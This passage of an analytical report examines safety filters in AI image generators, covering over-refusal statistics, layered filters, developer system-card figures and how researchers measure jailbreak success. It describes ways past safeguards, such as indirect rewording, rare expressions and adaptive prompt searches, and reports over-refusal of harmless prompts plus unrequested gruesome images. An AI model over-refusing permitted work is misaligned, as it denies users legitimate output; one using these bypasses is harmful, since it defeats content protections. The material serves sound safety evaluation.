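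False alarms accumulate across layers too. If one filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and the next blocks 1%, together they block 2.98% when their errors are independent and 2% when the errors fully overlap. Filters with independent errors help a provider catch more prohibited pictures, but they also block more harmless requests, which annoys ordinary users.

### Harmless requests that filters block

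Most of the captions in Qi and colleagues' tests are plain descriptions of everyday scenes, so a service that used GuardT2I at this setting would reject roughly half or more of its customers' ordinary prompts. The three commercial services blocked at most 4% of the same captions.

Because most requests are harmless, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than prohibited ones. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were prohibited, SafeGuider, at its rates for I2P and COCO, would block about 95 prohibited requests and about 150 harmless ones. GuardT2I, at its rates, would block about 75 prohibited requests and more than 47,000 harmless ones.

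Everyday captions are also an easy test because few contain words that might trigger a filter. Cheng and colleagues built OVERT to measure over-refusal on harder material. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, such as a request to illustrate a tutorial on blowing up structures with fireworks in the game Minecraft, and 1,785 harmful ones for comparison. A language model wrote the prompts in nine categories, including violence, privacy and copyright, and human checks found that more than 92% of those it had labelled harmless were harmless. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse, so the rates below describe difficult cases and are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet refusals. The rates come from a sample of 1,800 of the harmless prompts, with a smaller sample for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT.

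| System | Filters, according to Cheng and colleagues | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | The original safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | Prompt and image filters | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | Prompt and image filters | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | Image filter | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | Probably the same filters, set more strictly | 51.7% | 76.3% |

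Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between how safely the systems responded to harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones, which they call a fundamental trade-off. A single filter does have this trade-off, because lowering its threshold blocks more harmful and harmless content alike. This may be why the stricter of the two versions of DALL-E 3 refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 33 points more of the harmless ones. But a more accurate filter can reduce both kinds of error. DALL-E 3's developer interface refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, and SafeGuider did better than GuardT2I on both measures. Providers therefore cannot justify every false alarm as necessary for safety.

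The type of filter also affects which harmless requests get blocked. FLUX1.1 Pro's image filter blocked 97.0% of harmful prompts about violence but also 86.5% of the harmless ones. For prompts about individuals' privacy, it blocked only 10.0% of the harmful ones, since a picture of a document does not show whether its contents are private. On illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT both refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. They rejected a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted one for a realistic picture of criminals planning them.

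More recent systems still refuse harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated pictures, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and 44.0% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests. The refused prompts included neutral ones, such as a request about how Persian people see the world. Outsiders cannot tell whether a filter or the model itself caused these refusals.

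Some systems change a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. SafeGuider searches for words to drop so that the prompt scores as safe but stays close to its original meaning. On the sexual prompts from I2P, this reduced detections of nudity by 83% and still produced an image for every prompt. Rewriting prompts suits people who worded a request carelessly, but it can give them something they didn't ask for. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

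### The case for filters

Kim and Qi present concept erasure as a proactive alternative to external filtering, but for a hosted service, filters have several advantages over changing the weights. The provider can revise them in an afternoon. Many vision-language models, including those *SafeVision* (2025) used for comparison, take the written policy as part of their input, so a provider can add a rule by adding a sentence. The provider can also change a filter's threshold without changing the generator. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests, a stricter threshold for finished images reduced the success rate of two earlier attack methods to zero.

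Adding a rule to a filter does not damage the images that pass. A filter can check for a new category without getting worse at the existing ones, provided the new check runs separately, whereas CeFlune became less effective against nudity when it also had to erase other concepts. The provider can also delete a mistaken rule and restore the original service, while a model that has started drawing brick walls after safety fine-tuning is much harder to repair.

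A filter on finished images checks each one the same way, whether it was generated from a plain prompt, an uploaded photograph or one of the learned embeddings that defeated many erasure methods. It may therefore catch failures that the developer of an erasure method did not foresee.

Filtering can also cover content that nobody thought to erase. Erasure starts from a named concept, and a developer would struggle to name every possible use of a forged document. GPT-5.4 caught most of Zhu and colleagues' pictures with only a general policy covering ten areas of risk, but the guard models did not, so filtering this broadly requires a capable model and a policy that at least mentions the type of harm.

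Filters can matter for open-weight models too, because many people use those models through other people's apps, where only the developer can switch the filter off. Rando and colleagues argue that the secrecy around Stable Diffusion's checker harmed these developers in particular. A company that built a children's drawing app on the model in 2022 could have left the checker on and wrongly assumed that it blocked violence, with nothing in the documentation to show otherwise.

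## Refusal in generators that include a language model

A filter can only pass or block what it examines, but a language model in the same system can also reply that it won't make the picture, or write a prompt for something milder than the user requested. Whether this makes a generator harder to misuse depends on which component makes that decision and what information it has at that point.

### The path of a request

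In an addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) described an image generator built into ChatGPT, whereas DALL-E was a separate diffusion model. The new generator is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces before it, much as a language model predicts words. The chat model reads the conversation and decides whether to start a picture, so it is the first component that can refuse.

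OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes several more checks. The system's thinking mode, in which it reasons before drawing, also changes what the generator draws.

| Component | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | The conversation | Reply in words without starting a picture |
| Policy check | The request | Refuse before the request reaches the generator |
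| Input monitor | The prompt and any uploaded pictures | Stop generation |
| Thinking mode | The request and what the model has worked out about it | Draw something safer instead |
| Output monitor | The finished picture | Withhold it from the user |

In Images 2.0, safety classifiers checked for policy violations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that replaces these classifiers, a multimodal language model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. Images 2.5 also analyzes uploaded pictures and prompts together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can combine to produce a prohibited edit.

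Google's current generators combine language and image generation more closely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes the model behind Nano Banana 2 as natively multimodal, and the smaller model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) returns both text and images. Such a model can refuse by replying with text instead of an image.

### What the developers report

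OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to make it break the rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted the picture as a violation if the consensus of those judgments was that it broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which violations each layer of checks would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
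| Pictures that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Violations the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed violations, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

For the last row, OpenAI reports the opposite measure, "safe output", at 99.1% and 99.2%. Thinking mode has more pictures because it produced so few violations at first that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough.

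These counts also show how often both checks missed the same violation, which cannot be calculated from their separate error rates. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 of 685 violations and the prompt check missed 156. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the same violations, but they missed 27. In thinking mode, the expected number of shared misses was 56 and the actual number was 58. On this fixed set of prompts, shared misses were only slightly more common than independent errors would predict, though an attacker who adapts prompts to the checks could change that.

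The grader may miss some of the same prohibited pictures as the monitor, since both are AI models that classify pictures under OpenAI's policies. A prohibited picture that both miss counts as safe output.

OpenAI sorted the results for Images 2.5 into three outcomes: the system made a safe picture, blocked the request or picture, or showed the user an unsafe picture. Sunburst, the more precise of the two new models, showed unsafe pictures for 1.09% of prompts, and Flare, the faster one, for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI compared the models on the same prompts and found no statistically significant difference in these rates. The 1.64% is nearly twice the rate OpenAI had published for Images 2.0 in April, so the result probably depends on the test as well as the product.

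The outcomes varied greatly between kinds of content. These are the results for Sunburst in four of the categories:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

For sexual content, the service depends almost entirely on blocking. The 89.1% figure may include requests that the system stopped before drawing anything, so it may overstate the share that the generator would have drawn. For hate and violence, the system usually produced something the rules allow.

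Small samples make the category figures imprecise. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean that Sunburst showed one unsafe picture and Images 2.0 showed four. The percentages for extremism are consistent with 39 prompts. Sunburst showed no unsafe pictures in that category, but zero out of 39 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Neither of these evaluations measures over-refusal, so a service that refused every request would have a perfect score. In 2025, OpenAI measured both unsafe output and over-refusal for GPT-4o. Its "not_unsafe" score is the share of cases in which the system did not produce prohibited output, and its "not_overrefuse" score is the share in which the system did not refuse something the rules allow. According to OpenAI, adding the chat model's refusals to the other safeguards raised the first score from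 0.955 to 0.971 and lowered the second from 0.941 to 0.856. Unsafe outputs therefore fell by 1.6 percentage points, while unjustified refusals rose by 8.5.

Google's similar measure, "unjustified refusals", tests whether a model can respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives a change of −10.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. That figure is for a model that answers in text, and a relative change doesn't show how often either model refuses.

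Both companies have since updated their products. OpenAI introduced Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google moved its Pics app to Nano Banana 2.1 later that month.

### Knowing a word and recognising a picture

A language model that refuses a request before drawing has to predict from the words what the picture will show. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, found that models can be bad at this. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. ChatGPT-5 got about 6% of the checked details wrong in the drawings and 45% in the descriptions. For example, it drew the second Harry Potter poster almost perfectly but described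 Harry as holding a wand instead of a sword.

The gap could have come from how OpenAI built ChatGPT, so Aerni and colleagues repeated the test on two smaller open-weight models. They taught the models to draw 600 invented people by name, then asked multiple-choice questions about each person's eyes, hair and accessories. The models drew these features accurately but answered the questions little better than chance. Only the language part of each network had changed during training, so the models could use knowledge stored there to draw a person without being able to put it into words.

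For their safety test, the team used one of these models, Janus-Pro, with feet as a harmless stand-in for prohibited content. Janus-Pro handles text and pictures as one sequence of tokens. After reading a request, and before drawing anything, it either writes a refusal or produces a marker that starts a picture.

Aerni and colleagues first trained the model on 50 photographs of feet, so that it learned to draw them when given a very rare expression for feet. They then trained it to refuse 110 prompts that asked for feet using the ordinary word or variations such as misspellings, and to accept 110 harmless prompts. None of the refusal prompts used the rare expression, because the experiment simulates a developer who doesn't know it, much as a company might not know the code words of an online forum.

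The trained models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word, but on average only 24% of those that used the rare expression. They accepted every harmless request. The models could still draw feet when the team forced them to start a picture, whether or not they would have refused.

The model had learned to connect the word "feet" with refusing, and the rare expression with pictures of feet. To refuse the rare expression, it would have had to connect the expression with what it was about to draw, which the training had not taught it to do. This is suppression in the sense used earlier, because the refusal training changed which requests started a picture but left the ability to draw feet intact.

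Refusal rates varied widely between the only three training runs. Two of the resulting models never refused the rare expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time to produce that average. The third model had generalised much further than the others, even though they differed only in the random elements of training. A developer who didn't know the expression could not tell which kind of model they had.

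Three runs of a seven-billion-parameter model provide little evidence of how often this happens in a commercial product. The researchers planted the association themselves and used far less refusal training than a large company could. A larger model might also have been trained on text that explains an obscure expression. The experiment also had no output monitor, such as a classifier that checks the finished picture, which would have received an image of a foot whatever the user had called it.

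### Requests with the same meaning in a different form

Whether a model refuses can depend on how the user phrases a request, even when the model understands the request. Xu, Wang and Zhu (*Question, Then Affirm*, 2026) compared picture requests that state a harmful claim outright with requests that express the same claim indirectly, so that only the finished picture as a whole affirms it. They needed only ordinary access to each service.

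The main test used 300 requests whose direct versions had already failed once on OpenAI's gpt-image-2. On a second attempt, 16.3% of the direct versions produced a picture, which shows that refusal is partly a matter of chance. The indirect versions produced a picture 43.3% of the time, and nearly all of those pictures still endorsed the original claim.

The team chose these requests because the service had refused them, so the rates don't apply to requests in general. The effect was usually smaller on random samples. gpt-image-2 returned pictures for 78% of direct requests and 91% of indirect ones on 100 prompts from a set covering hate, fraud and other harms. For 100 hateful statements, the shares were 6% and 11%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Ideogram 4.5, another hosted generator, had the largest gap on the hateful statements, at 53% and 81%.

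Xu and colleagues could not tell which component of a hosted service had blocked a request. They therefore looked for the same effect in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open-weight language model, using text alone. It refused 29.6% of direct statements and 19.4% of the indirect versions. The researchers then picked 13 cases in which the model refused the direct statement but not the indirect one, and recorded its internal state z for both. The difference is

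m = z(direct) − z(indirect)

Adding m while the model processed the indirect version restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. This is a weak test because adding m replaces the indirect state with the direct one. A better test added the average of the 13 differences while the model processed requests that had not contributed to that average. This restored refusal in 11 of 15 cases but also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless requests that it had previously answered.

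In the cases that Xu and colleagues selected, the model's answers endorsed the harmful claim, which shows that it had interpreted the indirect version correctly, but it still did not refuse. The ability to interpret a request is therefore partly separate from the tendency to refuse it, at least in this model. Xu and colleagues caution that gpt-image-2 may behave as it does for other reasons.

Disguised requests have also worked against ChatGPT. *PC^2*, a January 2026 study of political images, used ChatGPT's ordinary web interface to request false and inflammatory scenes with real public figures. According to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, ChatGPT blocked all 240 plain requests, but disguised versions succeeded up to 86% of the time.

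Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported another failure to OpenAI on 28 January 2026. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) states that the company's testers got past ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained sexualised images. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* adds that ChatGPT produced gruesome pictures that nobody had directly requested. Such reports show that every layer can fail on the same request, but they do not measure how often this happens.

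### Would a stronger language model refuse better?

These failures may well be temporary. Unlike a keyword list, a capable language model can often work out what an unfamiliar expression means. It can use the whole conversation as context, predict what the finished picture will communicate, and then check the picture itself. GPT-5.4's results in the tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that vision-language models have already become much better at this last step.

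The results for Images 2.0 support part of this argument. OpenAI trained its thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, and that mode produced fewer than a third as many violations as standard mode. This training matters most when the other layers fail. It may also suit users who worded a request carelessly, since they get an image instead of an error message.

But thinking mode hardly changed what reached the user, because in effect it removed violations that the filters were already catching. For every 100 pictures, the number of violations that the filters would have caught fell from 21.1 in standard mode to 5.8 in thinking mode, while the number they would have missed stayed at just under one.

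This may be because every component catches obvious violations easily and struggles with the rest. Thinking mode may also sometimes develop an innocent-looking request into a picture that breaks the rules, which would explain why the prompt check caught only 47.8% of its violations. OpenAI's totals don't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, a stronger model will help only as far as it recognises the hard cases, and adding another component of similar ability will help little.

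The experiments on meaning cast doubt on whether better verbal reasoning is enough. Aerni and colleagues also told ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it, and its descriptions still contained far more errors than its drawings. They suggest letting a model produce images as part of its reasoning. An output monitor already does something similar by examining the picture itself, so a stronger model is probably most useful as the monitor. The image check in Images 2.0 still missed 12.7% of violations in standard mode and 23.1% in thinking mode.

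Interpreting requests more accurately also doesn't guarantee better refusals, as the Qwen experiment showed. Developers have to train the model to refuse the harmful requests it recognizes, and training it to refuse more can make it refuse harmless requests too. In the political study, a strict instruction to the model stopped every disguised request, but Help Net Security reports that in some cases it also made the model reject every harmless political prompt the researchers tried. A stronger model might reduce both errors at once, as a more accurate filter can, but the published figures for Images 2.0 and 2.5 can't confirm this because they don't measure over-refusal.

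The comparison between Images 2.0 and 2.5 also does not establish how much a language model helps as a policy check. The share of unsafe pictures fell from 1.64% to 1.09% with Sunburst, but the difference could be chance, and OpenAI had also changed the generator and the monitor's training. A fairer test would keep the generator and filters fixed and replace only the language model. The developer would send each version the same prohibited and harmless requests, several times each because the outcomes vary, and report the unsafe pictures shown and the harmless requests refused. It should also check whether the harmless requests produced the pictures users wanted, since a model that draws something milder without telling the user would otherwise appear never to over-refuse.

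## Refusal rates measured across generators

One of OpenAI's two published figures for unsafe output from Images 2.0 is almost twice the other, and outside researchers' figures for a single product can differ far more. Kharlapenko and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of DALL·E 3 with reported attack success rates of 86% and 31%. When they tried several published attacks on the same service, most never succeeded. Some of this spread reflects real differences between attacks, but much of it comes from how researchers count.

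### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited image. The refusal rate is the share of requests for which the system returns no image. The two don't have to add up to 100%, since a system can also respond to a prohibited request with a harmless image.

An attack success rate means little unless the researcher states what counts as an attempt, how many attempts each prompt gets, how much searching came before the measured attempts, which category of content the attack targeted, and who or what judged the images.

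Suppose a researcher sends a hosted generator ten disguised prompts for nudity, three times each. The service blocks 12 of the 30 attempts and returns 18 pictures. A strict judge finds explicit nudity in four of the pictures, two from one prompt and one each from two others. One of the four comes from a first try. A lenient judge, which also counts swimwear, flags pictures from six of the ten prompts. The researcher had tried 90 other prompts before choosing these ten, and none of them worked. The researcher also sends ten prompts for graphic violence, and seven of them succeed at least once.

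| What the researcher counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for nudity, strict judge | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| Pictures the service returned, strict judge | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| Prompts, first try only, strict judge | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Prompts, best of three tries, strict judge | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Prompts, best of three tries, lenient judge | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Prompts, best of three tries, strict judge, including the search | 3 of 100 | 3% |
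| Prompts for violence, best of three tries, strict judge | 7 of 10 | 70% |

All of these figures are correct. If the ten nudity prompts were all attempts to get the same picture, a study that counted goals instead of prompts could also report 100%, because the attacker eventually got that picture.

To estimate how often careless users will see a prohibited picture, a provider needs a rate per request, measured on requests like the ones those users make. A determined attacker can repeat prompts and discard failures, so the best-of-three rate is closer to what that attacker would experience, provided the researcher also reports how much effort the search took.

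Unsafe-image rates are confusing when it is unclear whether they count blocked requests. If a service blocks 80 of 100 requests and 15 of the 20 images it returns are unsafe, the rate is 15% of all requests but 75% of returned images. In its summary of ViSAFE Bench, a November 2026 benchmark, the AI security vendor Alice reported that high refusal rates hid unsafe images. Alice tested 14 image models with 1,510 adversarial prompts and found half of all outputs unsafe.

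Measured refusal rates also depend on the prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang et al.) criticises existing collections for covering few categories, labelling them coarsely and containing ineffective prompts. Prompts that would rarely produce a prohibited picture even without safeguards lower the attack success rate, and readers may wrongly credit the safeguards. Disguised prompts can raise the success rate. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which also tested the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, found image models relatively strong in regulated content categories but brittle when prompts were adversarial or ambiguous.

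### Testing the judge

The study by Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle, an AI security company, is useful mainly for how it measures success. They labelled about 1,300 generated pictures by hand as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as successes. They then compared automated judges with these labels.

NudeNet, the nudity detector behind many of the erasure results in earlier sections, missed most of the explicit pictures. It caught 5% of those from Nano Banana 2, 8% from DALL·E 3, 12% from Nano Banana Pro and 24% from GPT-Image-2. Other judges had the opposite problem. The labelled sample for Nano Banana 2 contained 87 pictures, 22 of them explicit, and the published percentages imply these counts:

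| Judge | Explicit pictures caught, of 22 | Other pictures flagged, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 1 | 5 |
| Q16 | 2 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written criteria | 20 | 16 |
| InternVL2 | 21 | 52 |

InternVL2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are vision-language models. InternVL2 flagged almost all of the pictures that people considered explicit, but also 80% of those they did not.

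These errors can completely change a success rate. If p is the true share of explicit pictures, r the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of other pictures that it flags, the measured rate is

p × r + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 10% of an attack's pictures are explicit. With the error rates in the table, the measured success rate would be 7% using NudeNet, 31% using Gemini and 82% using InternVL2. NudeNet's figure is closest to the true rate only because its misses and false alarms partly cancel out. It would miss nearly all the explicit pictures, and over 90% of the pictures it flagged would be false alarms.

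The labelled pictures came from attacks, which produce many near-misses, so the judges would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary pictures. NudeNet's poor results may also depend on where the pictures came from. A hosted service screens its pictures before returning them, which removes those a detector would easily recognise, so the prohibited pictures that remain are mostly hard cases. NudeNet caught 55% of the explicit pictures from Leonardo.ai, a hosted service whose safeguards the study's attack defeated much more often.

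This also explains how NudeNet can make failure rates look too high in one study and too low in another. It raised many false alarms in the earlier tests on erased versions of Stable Diffusion, but missed most of the violations on hosted services. A detector's accuracy on one set of images is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

Kharlapenko and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to score pictures from 0 to 1 against a written definition of each violation, and counted scores of at least 0.7 as positive. On a set of 582 labelled sexual or near-sexual pictures, 70% of those it flagged at this threshold were explicit, and it flagged 84% of all explicit pictures. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased precision to 95% but reduced the share of explicit pictures flagged to 39%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, flagged only 30% of explicit pictures at the 0.7 threshold, so a more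 capable model is not necessarily a better judge. GPT-4.1 refused to score 242 of the 582 pictures.

The human labels are imperfect too. The annotators belonged to the author team, so the people who developed the attack also decided whether it had succeeded. They labelled pictures without detailed guidance, and their agreement was moderate. The study reports it as Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

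where A is the average agreement between annotators and E is the agreement expected by chance. If they agreed 75% of the time and chance would give 50%, κ would be 0.5. For nudity, κ ranged from 0.46 to 0.57. For hateful pictures from DALL·E 3, it was only 0.24. Outside annotators might have drawn the line between borderline and explicit elsewhere, and a company that sells protection against such failures has a commercial reason to find them.

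### Earlier attacks scored again

Kharlapenko and colleagues used the calibrated judge to re-score the output of three earlier attacks, each of which had relied on its own judge to measure and improve its success.

| Attack | Generator | Success by the attack's own judge | Success by the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 | FLUX.2 with a lenient filter | 100% | 0% |
| Published at ICCV 2025 | FLUX.2 with a lenient filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (7%) |
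| Published at NeurIPS 2025 | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 requests (0.3%) |

An attack optimized to raise a judge's score will produce any picture that scores highly, including harmless ones that the judge wrongly flags. This is probably how an attack could reach 100% by its own measure even though the calibrated judge flagged none of its pictures as violations.

The fall from 52% to 0.3% overstates the judge's effect because the 52% counts prompts, each with 30 tries, while the 0.3% counts single requests. The three successful pictures came from at most three prompts, so the comparable rate per prompt is between 3% and 9%, which is still a large drop from 52% but much smaller than a factor of 170.

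In other cases, the drop comes from the generator. When the team reproduced three older prompt attacks on local models, the attacks succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, close to their published rates. On DALL·E 3, all three fell to zero, even when scored with their original judge, so a change of judge can't account for the drop. DALL·E 3 has stronger safeguards than the local models, and OpenAI may also have blocked those attacks since their publication.

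The team reproduced the attacks as best it could, but it had no usable code for some of them and substituted other language models or starting prompts, so the original developers' versions might do better. The results are good evidence that published success rates do not carry over to current services, but weaker evidence that the attacks never worked.

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which a stricter image filter defeated two of these attacks, used FLUX.2 as the generator throughout. A moderation model from OpenAI scored each finished picture for sexual content. After retraining with the calibrated judge, the two attacks succeeded in 8.3% and 13.0% of pictures when the service blocked those scoring above 0.85, and in none when it blocked those scoring above 0.05. Retraining the attacks against the stricter filter did not help, because they had almost no successes to learn from.

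These rates are therefore evidence about a whole service, not about what its generator can draw. Although the success rate for these attacks was zero, White Circle's own attack still succeeded with about 4.75% of prompts at the stricter threshold, according to the automated judge. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how many ordinary pictures of swimmers or dancers the stricter filter would block.

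### Results for three hosted services

For each service, the study used 2,500 image requests to search for prompts that worked, then 1,500 more to measure how well those prompts performed. Each prompt was tried three times and counted as a success if at least one picture was explicit. The table gives the rates from the second stage. All the pictures concern adult nudity, and GPT-Image-2 was at its default moderation setting.

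| Generator | Success by the automated judge | Success confirmed by people | Prompts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% | 21 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% | 31 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% | 91 |

Human review removed between a third and almost half of the prompts that the automated judge had counted as successful. It probably corrected only false positives, because the team used the judge to choose which pictures people would review. On labelled pictures from DALL·E 3, the judge detected 70% of the explicit ones. If it also missed 30% of the successful prompts here, the true success rate for DALL·E 3 would be about 19%.

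The rates also depend on each prompt getting three tries. If the tries were independent, DALL·E 3's rate of 13.33% per prompt would correspond to 4.7% per picture, and the other two services' rates to 3.3% and 1.1%. If all three pictures from each prompt turned out alike, the rate per picture would equal the rate per prompt. The true figures presumably lie between these extremes.

At three requests per prompt, 1,500 requests allow about 500 prompts. If those prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana 2, and half that for GPT-Image-2. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but GPT-Image-2's lower rate probably isn't. The study gives no confidence intervals for these rates. The real uncertainty is larger than these margins because successful prompts tend to resemble one another, and a second search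 might also have found better or worse prompts.

The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for repeated queries to the human-confirmed rates, counting a prompt and its three tries as one query. This works out to 63, 93 and 273 pictures for the three services. Two assumptions behind these numbers are doubtful.

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same, independent chance of success, but a few kinds of prompt may account for most of the successes. If GPT-Image-2's 3.27% success rate came entirely from 5% of the prompts, which succeeded 65% of the time, an attacker who had identified those prompts would need only three of them for a 95% chance of at least one success. The provider may also notice a successful kind of prompt and block it, which would prevent many successes at once.

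The formula also assumes that users can retry without charge or restriction. Providers can charge for each picture, limit the number of requests and close accounts that repeatedly trigger their filters. These obstacles evidently did not prevent White Circle from completing 4,000 requests on each service. The search for working prompts took 2,500 requests, compared with 63 for a likely success on DALL·E 3 afterwards. At the five seconds per picture assumed earlier, the search would take about three and a half hours. Someone given working prompts could skip it.

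White Circle withheld the prompts that worked, but Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) reports that the company planned to publish the attack code so that developers could reproduce the tests. Kharlapenko told reporters that the field has no agreed minimum standards for such tests, and White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent testing. White Circle could profit from such a requirement, but the disagreements over judges and units still support a common standard.

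### Violence, self-injury and hate

The same study measured four other categories, with weaker evidence. The team usually multiplied the automated judge's success rate by its precision on a small labelled sample, rather than checking every success by hand. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, the judge's success rate was 54.9%, but only 38% of the pictures it flagged in the sample were explicit violations, so the estimated rate is 0.549 × 0.38 = 20.9%.

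| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, confirmed by people | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

DALL·E 3 had the highest rate for nudity and by far the lowest for self-injury, so ranking the services by nudity alone would mislead anyone concerned with the other categories. GPT-Image-2's rates for hate and violence were many times its rate for nudity. Providers may have put more effort into blocking nudity, or hateful and violent pictures may be harder for a filter to classify, for the reasons given at the start of the report.

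The columns are not strictly comparable. On DALL·E 3, the team used a different attacker for self-injury and violence than for the other categories, and people checked the self-injury successes by hand. Runs for hate and suicide were shorter on all three services. On the two newer ones, each precision estimate for those categories comes from 30 flagged pictures that one person labelled. With 18 correct out of 30, the estimated precision is 60%, but the true value could plausibly be between about 42% and 75%.

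The adjustment also subtracts estimated false alarms but does not add the violations the judge missed. On the labelled self-injury pictures from Nano Banana 2, the judge caught only 58% of the violations, so even 47.0% may be too low.

### Newer models and later fixes

White Circle then tested newer models from both companies. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 failed in 20.7% of the attack attempts, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare failed in 7.8%, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. These numbers are second-hand, from EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*. If each attempt is again a prompt with three tries, an attacker would need 13 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one success on Nano Banana 2.1 and 37 on Flare, less than half as many as on the earlier models.

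Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* relays two possible explanations from White Circle. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the developers may have prioritized new abilities over safeguards. White Circle has not shown that either explanation is right. According to Watson, neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered questions about the results from the news site Ars Technica.

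OpenAI's test, described in the last section, found slightly fewer unsafe pictures from Flare than from Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both this result and White Circle's can be right, because OpenAI gave each model the same prompts, whereas White Circle's attack could adapt. A model might respond to a fixed set of prompts about as safely as its predecessor and still have more weaknesses that an adaptive search can find. Chance may also have affected White Circle's results, especially if it ran only one search per model.

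A refusal rate also depends on when it was measured, because a provider can change a hosted service at any time. MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* carries a BBC report on the weakness Mindgard found in ChatGPT. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company added safeguards against the prompt, but Mindgard said that slightly altered versions still produced disturbing pictures. A test of only the original prompt would have recorded a change from failure to success, a much larger improvement than a test that included variations would have shown.

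### Direct requests to open models

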